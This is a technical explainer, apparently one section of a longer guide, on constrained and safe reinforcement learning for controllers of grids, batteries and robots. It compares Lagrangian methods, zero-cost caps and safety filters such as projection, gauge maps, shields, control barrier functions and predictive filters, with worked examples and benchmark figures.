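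Averaging over time makes the second case even harder to detect. One minute a day at 1.15 per unit gives an average violation of 0.1 ÷ 1,440, or about 0.00007 per unit, which would pass under a cap of 0.0001. The engineer could set a separate cap for each bus, so that the other buses wouldn't mask a violation at one of them, but each cap would still average over time.

A learner can often earn more reward by breaking the limits as much as the cap allows. Belouadah and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated robots with a cap of 25 on the average cost of a run. In all four navigation tasks, the trained policies ended with costs between 23.4 and 24.4. This was the intended behavior, because the algorithm was designed to maximize reward within the cap.

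A better choice of cost can bring a cap on the average closer to a hard constraint. If each run lasts a day and has a cost of 1 if it contains any violation and 0 otherwise, the cap limits the probability that a day contains a violation, however long the violation lasts. This is much closer to what a grid operator needs, but the learner has to estimate a very small probability. With a cap of 0.001, estimating a single policy's violation probability to within about 10% would take around 100,000 simulated days, and the policy changes with every update.

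### A cap that no fixed weighting can meet

Even when an average is the right target, the Lagrangian method may not produce a policy that meets it. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with a robot that moves among three places. From the base $R_0$ it must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at $R_1$ and at least a third at $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability, so that the robot spends exactly a third of its time at each place.

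A weighted sum of rewards gives the robot 1 point for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step at $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step at $R_2$:

- If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can, which is half of the time. Only half remains for $R_1$ and $R_2$ together, when they need two thirds.
- If either weight is above 1, the robot goes to the place with the larger weight and stays there.
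- If both weights are exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the score gives no guidance.

If one weight is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the robot has no reason to visit the place with the lower weight. So no choice of weights makes the required policy the only best one. The earlier example of a controller that may fail 10% of the time has the same problem.

The lowest bound, reached with both weights at 1, still equals the best reward, a third, but it doesn't identify the policy that earns it. In general, a weighted sum always has a best policy that never randomises, but a constrained problem may need a policy that does. During training, the multipliers rise and fall, and the robot switches between staying and leaving. Averaged over the whole of training, it spends the right share of time in each place, but an engineer who stops at any point and installs the current policy gets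 one that breaks the constraint.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by continuing to update the multipliers after training. They treat $\lambda$ as part of the state, so the network learns what to do for every combination of state and multiplier. When the robot is in use, the multiplier starts at zero and the same update rule adjusts it based on what the robot does. If the robot has spent too little time at $R_1$, the multiplier $\lambda_1$ records the shortfall so far and grows until the policy sends the robot there.

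They prove that the long-run averages then meet their constraints with probability one, and that the reward comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far a single step's reward can differ from its target. In a larger simulation, the robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs met these targets over 200,000 steps.

The method would suit the yearly allowance for time outside the ordinary frequency band, because the controller could track how much of the allowance the grid had used. It would be useless for the 0.8 Hz limit, because the multiplier responds only to violations that have already happened and the proof covers only the average over an unlimited time.

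The counterexample matters less for hard limits. A policy that must never break a limit may use only the actions that keep the plant safe. Removing the other actions leaves an ordinary learning problem, which has a best policy that doesn't randomise if the plant has finitely many states and actions.

### Setting the cap to zero

The natural response is to set $d=0$. Costs are never negative, so their expected total can be zero only if the probability of any violation is zero. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this step to turn a strict safety requirement into a form that existing algorithms accept. They argue that a positive cap makes no sense when every violation is a catastrophe.

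The argument is correct, and it resolves the example of the 100-minute violation. In theory, a cap of zero is a hard constraint for every disturbance that can occur in training, though not for disturbances that the simulator leaves out. In practice, an algorithm has trouble reaching that cap even for the simulated plant.

The proofs behind Lagrangian methods usually assume that some policy meets the cap with room to spare. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues and Belouadah and colleagues both make this assumption. To see what it does, suppose a policy $\pi'$ has a cost of $d-\xi$, where $\xi$ is the slack. The best reward $J^*$ equals the lowest bound $g(\lambda^*)$, which is at least $L(\pi',\lambda^*)=J(\pi')+\lambda^*\xi$. Rearranging gives

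$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J^*-J(\pi')}{\xi}.$$

The slack therefore keeps the ideal multiplier finite. With a cap of zero, no policy can have a cost below the cap, so $\xi$ is zero and this bound no longer applies.

Setting the cap to zero also changes how the multiplier updates. A positive cap lets the multiplier fall by up to $\eta d$ after a batch without violations, but with $d=0$ the rule becomes $\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta J_C$ and the multiplier can never fall. Wagner and colleagues point out that performance then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value, because a small one permits violations and a large one can leave the policy permanently overcautious.

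The multiplier may also never stop growing. In the earlier example of a server hall with three random loads, the best policy for a penalty of $\lambda$ breaks the limit with an hourly probability of about $0.47/\lambda^{1.5}$. If that probability is the cost and the step size $\eta$ is 1, each update adds less than the last. Raising the multiplier from 2 to 1,000 takes about 27 million updates, even if the cost estimates are exact, and the policy would still have the 12% yearly chance of a violation calculated earlier. A larger step size would speed this up, but one unlucky batch could then push the multiplier too high, and later updates could not lower it.

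In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the cost from samples. Wagner and colleagues collected 20,000 steps for each update. If a policy breaks a limit once in 200,000 steps, about 90% of such batches contain no violation, so their measured cost is zero. The policy then appears to meet the cap, and the update can optimize for reward. For a controller that acts once a second, this policy would break its limit every two or three days. A small positive cap allows some violation, but the violations are still too rare to measure.

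CPO has a different problem with a cap of zero. An untrained policy almost always exceeds that cap, so training begins with recovery steps that ignore reward. Wagner and colleagues use a two-step example to show that CPO may never regain the reward lost in these steps. In a cooling-plant version of the example, the controller first decides whether to enter an economy mode, which earns the reward. In that mode, it chooses between a safe setting and one that may overheat the hall. The best policy enters the mode and uses the safe setting.

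An untrained policy picks settings at random, so entering the mode raises its constraint cost. CPO's recovery step reduces this cost as fast as it can, so it never makes entering the mode more likely. If the policy starts with a 50% chance of entering, it never gets more than half of the maximum reward, even though there is a policy that gets the full reward with no violations.

### What recent methods achieve near zero

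SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation), by Wagner and colleagues, sets a milder requirement for each update. It calculates the largest cost reduction available within the trust region and requires a fixed share of it, 75% in their main tests. The rest of the permitted change can go towards increasing reward. In practice, the algorithm computes one step that favours reward and one that reduces cost, then combines them with just enough weight on the second to reach the required reduction.

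In the economy-mode example, this allows the agent to make the unsafe setting less likely instead of only avoiding the mode. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for finite problems with exact updates, the cost converges to the lowest achievable level and the reward converges to the best available at that cost. The lowest achievable cost is zero if a zero-cost policy exists.

They compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms, each with a cap of zero, on simulated robots that had to avoid hazards or keep to a speed limit. Each policy trained for 20 million steps. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one violation at the end of training, and the average reward for two of the algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with the multiplier update described above.

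| Task | SB-TRPO, violations | CPO, violations | PPO-Lagrangian, violations | SB-TRPO, reward | CPO, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 1% | 1% | 14% | 7.5 | 0.96 |
| Point Push | 21% | 23% | 41% | 0.43 | −1.6 |
| Car Push | 29% | 7% | 35% | 0.53 | −1.4 |
| Point Goal | 32% | 14% | 53% | 2.4 | −1.5 |
| Car Goal | 34% | 18% | 55% | 2.1 | −0.89 |
| Hopper | under 1% | 0% | 42% | 860 | 880 |
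| Swimmer | 2% | 1% | 43% | 49 | −3.8 |

SB-TRPO earned a positive reward in every task, while CPO's reward was negative in five of the seven. But in the Car Push task and both Goal tasks, CPO had less than 60% as many runs with violations as SB-TRPO, and on Hopper it matched SB-TRPO's reward with no violations. All 11 algorithms had violations in at least 7% of runs in the Push and Goal tasks. Requiring SB-TRPO to achieve a larger share of the possible cost reduction made it safer, but its reward fell almost in proportion.

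These figures come from training runs, in which the policy still chooses its actions partly at random. A finished controller that always takes its most likely action might do better. The tasks are also quite different from controlling a grid. But the figures do test whether a cap of zero produces zero violations, and in the harder tasks it clearly didn't.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, try to give the learner a better signal than the total cost. Their method, CCPO, trains a network to estimate how much danger lies ahead of each state. If $s(x)$ is the present danger in state $x$, from 0 for a safe state to nearly 1, the estimate satisfies

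$$F(x)=s(x)+\gamma\,(1-s(x))\,\mathbb{E}[F(x')],$$

where $x'$ is the next state. A state that is safe now but leads to a violation gets a value above zero, so the learner receives a warning before the violation itself. When the directions that improve reward and reduce danger conflict, the algorithm removes the part of each that opposes the other.

On four robot tasks, the share of runs with a violation was 4.91%, 0.48%, 0.30% and 4.49%, compared with 50.17%, 46.89%, 4.79% and 26.12% for CPO. CPO did much worse here than in the tests by Wagner and colleagues, so the two results are probably not comparable. If each run were a day of operation, 0.30% would mean a violation on about one day a year, and 4.91% would mean a violation on about 18.

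Hao and colleagues also simulated a car braking for an obstacle, which is closer to a physical plant with known equations. CCPO and CPO both stopped in time from all 15 starting states tested, but CCPO's cost averaged 1.05% above the optimum, while CPO's averaged 39.44% above it. The other three methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, each failed from at least one state. Hao and colleagues' proof that each update improves both safety and reward assumes exact gradients, which a learner that works from samples doesn't have.

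PROSH, the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, gives the controller a running budget for future cost and trains a network to estimate the lowest cost achievable after each action. If the policy's planned mix of actions would exceed the budget, the algorithm shifts some probability to the action it estimates to be safest. They call this a shield, but it keeps only the expected cost within the budget, up to an error that depends on the accuracy of the cost network. In their example with a cap of 0.5, the shield would still permit the costly action half the time.

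Wagner and colleagues attribute some of the remaining violations to rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates from limited samples, problems that all these methods share. They recommend pairing even their own algorithm with safeguards that act while the controller is running.

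## How can a controller be built to choose only safe actions?

An engineer can build such a controller by finding a set of safe states that the plant never has to leave, and then allowing only actions that keep the plant in that set. The learning algorithm chooses among those actions, and if it proposes any other, a safety filter replaces it before it reaches the plant. Every filter requires some knowledge of how the plant responds to actions. The set becomes hard to compute for large plants, although a 2026 method avoids computing it in full.

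### The invariant set and the safe action set

Suppose a battery has to keep a small grid's frequency within 0.1 Hz of its normal value. Let $x$ be the deviation in hertz. In this invented example, the deviation one step later is

$$x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t+d_t,\qquad |x|\le 0.1,\quad |u|\le 0.05,\quad |d|\le 0.02.$$

At each step, the grid's damping removes a tenth of the frequency deviation. The battery can then shift the frequency by up to 0.05 Hz in either direction, and load changes can shift it by up to 0.02 Hz.

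Tabas and Zhang use the standard definition of a *robust controlled-invariant set*, which is a set $S$ of states where some policy can keep the plant forever, from any starting point in $S$ and under any allowed sequence of disturbances. In the battery example, the whole permitted range from −0.1 to 0.1 is such a set. The hardest states are at the ends. From $x=0.1$, damping reduces the deviation to 0.09, and the loads may then push it up to 0.11. The battery must therefore remove at least 0.01, and it can remove up to 0.05.

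The *safe action set* $\Omega(x)$ contains every action that keeps the next state in $S$ under every allowed disturbance:

$$\Omega(x)=\{u\in U:\; 0.9x+u+d\in S\ \text{ for all } d\in D\}.$$

Here $U$ is the range of possible actions and $D$ the range of possible disturbances. Only the two extreme disturbances matter, because they push the next state furthest up and furthest down. This gives

$$\max(-0.05,\,-0.08-0.9x)\;\le\; u\;\le\;\min(0.05,\,0.08-0.9x).$$

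At $x=0$ every action the battery can take is safe. At $x=0.05$ the safe actions run from −0.05 to 0.035, and at $x=0.1$ they run from −0.05 to −0.01.

A controller that always chooses from $\Omega(x)$ never breaks the limit. The proof is by induction:

1. The plant starts in $S$.
2. Suppose it is in $S$ at step $t$. Because $S$ is invariant, $\Omega(x_t)$ contains at least one action. Whichever of its actions the controller takes, the next state is in $S$, by the definition of $\Omega$.
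3. The plant is therefore in $S$ at step 1, hence also at step 2, and so on without end. Since $S$ lies inside the limits, the plant never breaks them.

The proof does not depend on how the controller picks an action from the set. A network with random parameters stays within the limit as reliably as a trained one, so the guarantee holds from the first step of training. It also holds for rare sequences of disturbances, such as every load staying at its maximum, even if they never occurred in training.

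### Why one step ahead may not be enough

The battery example is easy because damping helps the controller. Suppose deviations grow by half at each step, so that $x_{t+1}=1.5x_t+u_t+d_t$, with the same ranges as before. The deviation then rises from 0.07 to 0.075, 0.083, 0.094 and 0.111 under the worst disturbance, even with the battery at full power. The plant was therefore already unviable at 0.07, although it was inside its limit, like the server hall that was still cool after all its chillers had broken down.

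A filter that checked only whether the next state was within 0.1 would let the plant reach 0.07 and then run out of safe actions. The invariant set prevents this by leaving out such states. Koenighofer and colleagues describe how to find these states in a plant with finitely many states by working backwards from the violations. The algorithm marks every state from which some disturbance can force a violation in one step, whatever the controller does. It then marks the states from which a disturbance can force the plant into a marked state, and repeats this until there are no new states to mark.

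In the unstable example, the same procedure first removes deviations above 0.087, then those above 0.078, 0.072 and 0.068 in successive steps. The boundary converges to 0.06, where the battery at full power can just hold the deviation steady against the worst disturbance. The largest invariant set therefore runs from −0.06 to 0.06, although the limit is 0.1.

Tabas and Zhang's grid has continuous states, so they instead search for an invariant set and a linear controller $u=Kx$ together, making the set as large as they can. The controller must keep the grid in the set under every disturbance, the set must lie inside the limits, and the controller must never require more power than the batteries have. Restricting the search to linear controllers and sets with flat sides makes the problem solvable, but the result may be smaller than the largest invariant set. The engineer does this calculation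 once, before training. The learned policy can still be nonlinear, as long as it chooses from the safe action set.

### Moving an unsafe action to the nearest safe one

The simplest filter is *projection*, which leaves a safe action unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe action. At $x=0.1$ the largest safe action is −0.01, so a proposal of +0.02 becomes −0.01, while a proposal of −0.03 is unchanged.

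With many batteries the action is a list of numbers and the safe action set is a region with many sides. Finding its closest point usually takes a small optimisation at every step. Dalal and colleagues replace this with a formula. For each limited quantity, such as a temperature, they predict the next reading as

$$\bar c+g^\top a,$$

where $\bar c$ is the present reading, $a$ is the action and $g$ measures how strongly each part of the action changes the reading in one step. A neural network calculates $g$ from the state. If the policy proposes $\mu$ and the cap is $C$, the safety layer has to solve

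$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert a-\mu\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c+g^\top a\le C.$$

To solve it, attach a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ to the limit and set the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero. This gives $a=\mu-\lambda g$, so the correction moves the action directly against $g$, the direction that raises the reading fastest. If the proposal already meets the cap, no correction is necessary and $\lambda=0$. If it doesn't, the smallest correction puts the predicted reading exactly at the cap:

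$$\bar c+g^\top(\mu-\lambda g)=C.$$

Solving for $\lambda$ and combining the two cases gives

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g^\top\mu+\bar c-C}{g^\top g}\right),\qquad a=\mu-\lambda g.$$

In the battery example, the exact worst-case prediction at $x=0.1$ is $0.11+u$. Putting 0.11 in place of $\bar c$, with $g=1$, $\mu=0.02$ and $C=0.1$, gives $\lambda=0.03$ and an action of −0.01, the same as before.

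Dalal and colleagues' own prediction is cruder, because it starts from the present reading and leaves out damping and disturbances. Here it would be $0.1+u$, so the layer would change +0.02 to 0, and the worst disturbance would then take the deviation to 0.11. The engineer has to lower the cap to allow for such errors. A cap of 0.08 is low enough at every state in this example, and with it the layer changes +0.02 to −0.02. Dalal and colleagues set their caps slightly inside the real limits to allow for inertia.

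The formula assumes that at most one limit needs a correction at a time. With several limits, the layer calculates a $\lambda$ for each and applies only the largest. Suppose neither of two batteries may discharge, and the policy proposes discharging them by (0.02, 0.01). The layer corrects the larger excess and applies (0, 0.01), which still breaks the second limit. Dalal and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for a robot avoiding walls, because usually only one wall is close. On a grid, however, one disturbance can push several voltages or line loadings towards their limits together.

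They suggest two ways round this. One is to combine limits into a single quantity, such as the distance to the nearest wall. This worked about equally well in a preliminary test with two limits. The other is to try every combination of limits that might need correcting, which is practical if only a few can need correcting at once.

### Rescaling every output of the network

Tabas and Zhang design the network so that it can't output an unsafe action and therefore needs no correction. Its last layer produces numbers between −1 and 1, and a fixed formula, the *gauge map*, converts them into safe actions.

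The map needs an action known to be safe to start from, and the linear controller supplies it. In the battery example, $u=-0.3x$ works because it reduces the next deviation to $0.6x+d$, which is at most 0.08, and never requires more than 0.03 from the battery. At $x=0.1$ it gives −0.03, and the safe actions extend 0.02 on either side of that value. If the network outputs 0.5, the map moves halfway from −0.03 to the upper limit of −0.01 and applies −0.02. An output of 1 gives −0.01, and an output of −1 gives −0.05.

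The linear action can be closer to one end than the other. At $x=0.05$ it is −0.015, and the ends are −0.05 and 0.035. An output of 0.5 moves the action halfway to the upper end, giving 0.01, and an output of −0.5 moves it halfway to the lower end, giving −0.0325.

With several batteries, the network's output $v$ is a point in a box, and the map keeps its direction and changes its length. Let $Q$ be the safe action set measured from the linear action, with sides given by $F_i^\top w\le g_i$. The *gauge* of $v$ is the factor by which $Q$ would have to grow or shrink for its edge to pass through $v$:

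$$\gamma_Q(v)=\max_i\frac{F_i^\top v}{g_i}.$$

The action is then

$$u=Kx+\frac{\lVert v\rVert_\infty}{\gamma_Q(v)}\,v,$$

where $\lVert v\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in $v$. A point 50% of the way to the edge of the box lands 50% of the way to the edge of the safe action set. In the one-battery example, $\gamma_Q(0.5)=0.5/0.02=25$, and $0.5/25\times0.5=0.01$, which added to −0.03 gives −0.02 again.

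The calculation is quick because the worst disturbance for each side of the invariant set doesn't depend on the state, so the engineer can work it out in advance. At each step, the controller only updates the sides of the safe action set and finds the largest of a list of ratios. Tabas and Zhang compare this with an earlier design in which the network chooses weights for the corners of the safe action set. With corners at −0.05 and −0.01, weights of 25% and 75% also give an action of −0.02. But that design works only for very simple shapes, because the controller has to keep track of all the corners.

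The map provably reaches every safe action exactly once, so the restriction doesn't exclude any safe policy that the network could otherwise approximate. The proof covers states strictly inside the invariant set. On the boundary of that set, the linear action may also lie on the boundary of the safe action set, and the formula would then divide by zero. In that case, a program can apply the linear action itself, which is still safe.

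### Rejecting unsafe actions

Projection and the gauge map use the shape of the safe action set, but a simpler filter only needs to test whether each proposed action is safe. *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of this filter for a simulated site with a wind turbine, solar panels, a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, a heat store and a battery.

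Their *SafeFallback* algorithm works as follows:

1. The learner observes the state and proposes an action.
2. The program checks the action against the constraint functions.
3. If the action passes, the plant carries it out. If it fails, a fallback controller chooses the action instead.
4. The learner records the action that the plant carried out, with its reward and the next state.
5. If the filter rejected the learner's proposal, the learner also records that proposal with a lower reward.

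In the battery example, suppose the fallback controller is $-0.3x$. At $x=0.1$, a proposal of +0.02 fails the check, so the battery applies −0.03 instead. This changes the action more than projection would, because the fallback ignores the proposal. For an energy site, the fallback can be a simple priority order for running equipment. Ceusters and colleagues say such an order is commonly available or easy to write.

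The extra record in step 5 is fictitious, because it pairs the rejected action, which the plant never executed, with the next state that the fallback action produced.

*GiveSafe*, their other algorithm, has no fallback controller. When an action fails the check, the learner receives a penalty, the plant stays where it is, and the learner proposes again until an action passes. If the learner picks at random from the battery's range at $x=0.1$, 40% of its proposals are safe, so it needs 2.5 tries on average. With 12 independent batteries in the same position, all 12 proposals would be safe about once in 60,000 tries.

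The published loop does not limit the number of tries. A trained network that always gives the same output in the same state would repeat a rejected action forever, so a deployed controller would need some randomness or a time limit with a fallback.

Neither algorithm solves an optimisation problem, and the constraint function can be any program that returns true or false. Ceusters and colleagues describe the result as a hard guarantee during both training and use, but the guarantee depends on what the constraint function checks. For the damped battery, it only needs to check that the next state stays within 0.1 under the worst disturbance. For the unstable version, it would have to use the invariant set's limit of 0.06, because otherwise the filter could accept an action that leaves no safe action for the next step.

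### Shields for plants with a few fixed actions

For equipment with only a few settings, such as a breaker that is open or closed, an engineer can calculate a filter called a *shield* from a formal model of the plant, typically one with finitely many states and actions. Koenighofer and colleagues describe two ways to attach it. A *pre-shield* gives the learner a list of the safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the learner choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

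Suppose the battery in the example has only five settings: −0.05, −0.025, 0, 0.025 and 0.05. At $x=0.1$, a pre-shield would offer only −0.05 and −0.025. A post-shield that replaces each unsafe setting with the nearest safe one would change 0.025 to −0.025.

To calculate the shield, the engineer treats the disturbance as an opponent trying to force a violation. The backward algorithm described above marks all states from which the opponent can succeed. The remaining states form an invariant set, which this literature calls the winning region, and the shield allows every action that is certain to keep the plant there. The computation time grows only linearly with the size of the model. Afterwards, the shield can look up the safe actions at each step.

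The size of the model is the main obstacle. The designer has to divide continuous quantities into cells, and an action counts as safe in a cell only if it is safe from every point in it. In the cell from 0.03 to 0.04, for example, the battery action 0.05 is safe at the lower end but not at the upper end, so the shield forbids it throughout the cell. With smaller cells, the shield forbids fewer safe actions, but the model has more states. Tabas and Zhang's nine-bus grid has six state variables, and dividing each into 100 cells would give $10^{12}$ states. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states.

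If no policy is safe against every disturbance, a shield can limit the probability of a violation instead. It allows an action if the controller could take it and still keep the probability of a violation over the next $h$ steps at or below a threshold. The controller can still exceed the threshold by taking risky actions repeatedly. In an example from Koenighofer and colleagues, the threshold is 10% over four steps, and the controller chooses between a harmless action and one that causes a violation 10% of the time. The shield allows the risky action at every step because the controller could choose the harmless one afterwards, but a controller that takes the risky action four times in a row has a 34% chance of a violation.

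### Control barrier functions

Many engineers model plants in continuous time with equations of the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $f$ describes how the state changes by itself and $g$ describes how the action $u$ affects it. They often describe the invariant set by a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the battery's upper limit, $h(x)=0.1-x$, which is the remaining margin.

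*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a 1940s theorem by Nagumo, which states that a plant stays in the set if and only if $h$ never decreases when the plant is at the edge. Some later methods required $h$ never to decrease anywhere, which is safe but much too strict, because the plant could never use any of its margin.

A *control barrier function* allows the margin to shrink, but more slowly as the plant gets closer to the edge. The function $h$ qualifies if, in every state, at least one available action satisfies

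$$\nabla h(x)^\top\left[f(x)+g(x)u\right]\ge-\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The engineer chooses the function $\alpha$, which increases with $h$ and is zero when $h$ is zero. Of the actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter applies the one closest to the proposal. Because the inequality is linear in $u$, this is the same kind of projection that Dalal and colleagues solve. With one limit and no bounds on the action, its solution has the same kind of formula.

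The battery example moves in steps, so the equivalent condition limits the share $a$ of the margin that can disappear in one step, even under the worst disturbance:

$$0.1-(0.9x+u+0.02)\ \ge\ (1-a)(0.1-x).$$

With $a=1$, this becomes $u\le0.08-0.9x$, which is the upper end of the safe action set. With $a=0.5$, it becomes $u\le0.03-0.4x$. At $x=0.1$, both rules cap $u$ at −0.01. At $x=0.05$, the stricter rule caps $u$ at 0.01 instead of 0.035, so the controller starts to slow the rise in $x$ before $x$ reaches the limit. A second function, $0.1+x$, covers the lower limit in the same way.

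The condition also helps if an unmodelled event pushes the plant outside the set. Suppose the deviation reaches 0.12. With $a=0.5$, the rule requires an action of −0.018 or lower, which brings the deviation down to 0.11 or less after one step and 0.105 or less after two. Ames and colleagues prove that, in continuous time, any controller that meets the condition steers the plant back towards the set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to plants that behave somewhat differently from the equations.

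Finding $h$ is harder than using it. The distance to the limit often fails as a choice of $h$ because the action affects the limited quantity only indirectly. In Tabas and Zhang's grid, a battery changes a generator's frequency at once, but the generator's rotor angle changes only as the frequency deviation acts over time. If $h$ is the margin to the angle limit, $u$ drops out of the inequality, so the filter cannot help satisfy it by changing $u$. The engineer needs a function that also includes the frequency, so that the filter reacts when the angle is still within its limit but moving towards it too fast. The function must also account for the battery's power limit, because the filter cannot guarantee safety if meeting the condition takes more power than the battery can supply.

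### Filters that plan a way back

A *predictive safety filter* replaces most of the calculation in advance with a search at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, start with a small *terminal set* in which a known controller is safe forever. The filter then looks for a plan of $N$ actions that leads from the present state into that set. In the simplest version, without uncertainty, it solves

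$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\lVert u_0-u_{\text{proposed}}\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\ \ x_i\in X,\ \ u_i\in U,\ \ x_N\in S_{\text{terminal}},$$

where $f$ now gives the next state, $X$ is the set of states within the limits and $x_0$ is the present state. The filter applies only the first action and plans again at the next step. If a plan exists that begins with the learner's own proposal, the proposal goes through unchanged.

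When the filter cannot find a full-length plan, it plans over the steps that remained in its last successful plan. Once those steps run out, the terminal set's controller takes over. The plant therefore always has a fallback that was checked earlier.

For the battery, suppose the terminal set runs from −0.05 to 0.05, with $-0.3x$ as its controller. From $x=0.1$, a one-step plan can't reach it, because even at full power the worst disturbance leaves the deviation at 0.06. A two-step plan can. If the plan fixes both actions in advance, they have to work for any two disturbances, and together these can add $0.9\times0.02+0.02=0.038$ to the final deviation. With full power in the second step, the first action has to satisfy

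$$0.081+0.9u_0-0.05+0.038\le0.05,$$

so $u_0$ is at most −0.021. The filter changes the proposal of +0.02 to −0.021, which is more cautious than projection with the full invariant set. In return, the engineer only had to prove that a smaller set was safe.

Longer plans can reach the terminal set from further away, but uncertainty accumulates with each step. Over three steps, the disturbances can shift the final deviation by 0.054 in either direction, and that range is too wide to fit in the terminal set. The plan would then need to react to the disturbances as they happen.

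For uncertain models, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits along the plan to allow for growing prediction errors. Their guarantee then holds with a chosen probability over the whole run, so it is a hard guarantee only in their simplified case with an exact model. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a recovery stage for when errors have pushed the plant to a state with no valid plan. This stage allows violations of the planning limits but keeps them as small as possible, and it steers the plant back to where the ordinary filter works.

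### What each filter needs, and when it acts

The table compares the methods. The last column gives the battery's action at $x=0.1$ after a proposal of +0.02, except where it states otherwise.

| Method | Computed at every step | Needed in advance | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact projection | Nearest safe action | Plant equations, range of disturbances, invariant set | −0.01 |
| Safety layer (Dalal and colleagues) | One formula per limit | Recorded steps with varied actions, lowered caps | −0.02 with a cap of 0.08 |
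| Gauge map (Tabas and Zhang) | Sides of the safe action set and one rescaling | As for projection, plus a safe linear controller | −0.02 for an output of 0.5 |
| SafeFallback | One check | Constraint functions, fallback controller | −0.03 |
| GiveSafe | Checks until one passes | Constraint functions | Any safe action |
| Shield | Lookup of safe actions | Finite model of the plant and its disturbances | −0.025 for a proposal of 0.025 |
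| Control barrier function | Nearest action that meets the inequality | Plant equations, barrier function | −0.01 |
| Predictive filter | A plan of several steps | Plant model, terminal set and its controller | −0.021 |

All of these filters can act during both training and use, because they need only the current state and, in most cases, the proposed action. The gauge map is part of the policy, so an engineer can't leave it out of either. Dalal and colleagues' layer is active from the first step of reinforcement learning, but not while the engineer collects the data to fit it.

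An engineer can also train a policy without a filter, for example in a simulator, and add one before the policy controls the real plant. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) calls this "post-shielding" and uses "pre-shielding" for a shield that is already active in training. Koenighofer and colleagues use the same terms for shields that act after and before the learner chooses an action, respectively. "Post-shield" can therefore have either meaning in a paper.

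### Extending the filters to larger systems

Most of these methods need an invariant set, and general ways of computing one become impractical as the number of state variables grows. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) checked a grid of 201 × 121 × 201 points, or about 4.9 million, to map the states from which a simulated vehicle with three state variables could recover. With similar spacing, ten variables would need about $10^{22}$ points.

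PS2-RL defines the set implicitly, through simulation. It builds on an existing technique called a backup control barrier function, which needs two ingredients: a small *base set* around a resting point, where a simple linear controller is provably safe, and a fallback controller meant to bring the plant there. A state counts as recoverable if a simulation of the fallback controller from that state reaches the base set within a fixed time $T$ without breaking any limit. The recoverable states form an invariant set, because a plant in any of them can follow the fallback controller to the base set and stay there.

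The size of this set depends on the fallback controller. In the unstable battery example without disturbances, $x_{t+1}=1.5x_t+u_t$. A fallback controller that limits the battery's power to 0.03 can recover only from deviations below 0.06. One that uses the full 0.05 can recover from deviations of almost 0.1, given enough time. Engineers have usually designed fallback controllers by hand, and these often recover from only a small part of the states from which a better controller could recover.

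Yun and colleagues instead train the fallback controller with reinforcement learning. It receives a score of $\beta^N$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, if it reaches the base set safely in $N$ steps, and zero if it breaks a limit or never arrives, so faster safe returns score higher. The network doesn't have to be proven reliable, because any state from which it fails in simulation doesn't count as recoverable. A poor fallback network therefore makes the set of recoverable states smaller but not unsafe.

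In a second phase, they train the policy that does the actual task, with a projection layer after it. At every step the layer does the following:

1. It simulates the fallback controller from the present state.
2. It calculates how a small change in the state would alter that simulated path.
3. It turns these results into linear limits on the present action, one set for each point along the path and one for the base set at the end.
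4. It applies the action closest to the policy's proposal that meets all of them.

As long as the plant is in a recoverable state, the fallback controller's action satisfies the safety limits, so the safety layer has a solution. Gradients can pass through the layer, so the policy learns with it in place.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks whose target paths deliberately crossed the limits. The vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre line while following a path that swung 2.5 metres to each side. A quadrotor drone with ten state variables had to stay within a height limit of 3 metres while following a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test episodes for each trained policy. The table compares the methods that had a filter or other built-in protection. The errors are typical distances from the target path. Because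 the path crosses the limits, a safe controller cannot avoid some error.

| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed fallback | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned fallback | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

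Model predictive shielding also relies on a recovery controller, and Yun and colleagues gave it more time to recover than they gave their own method. Learning the fallback controller roughly halved the error in both tasks. It also let the drone recover from 84% of relevant states, up from 60%, and from 69.3% of those near the ceiling, up from 35.5%. In a separate vehicle test that allowed more recovery time, the learned controller's set covered 98% of the largest possible invariant set on the part they examined.

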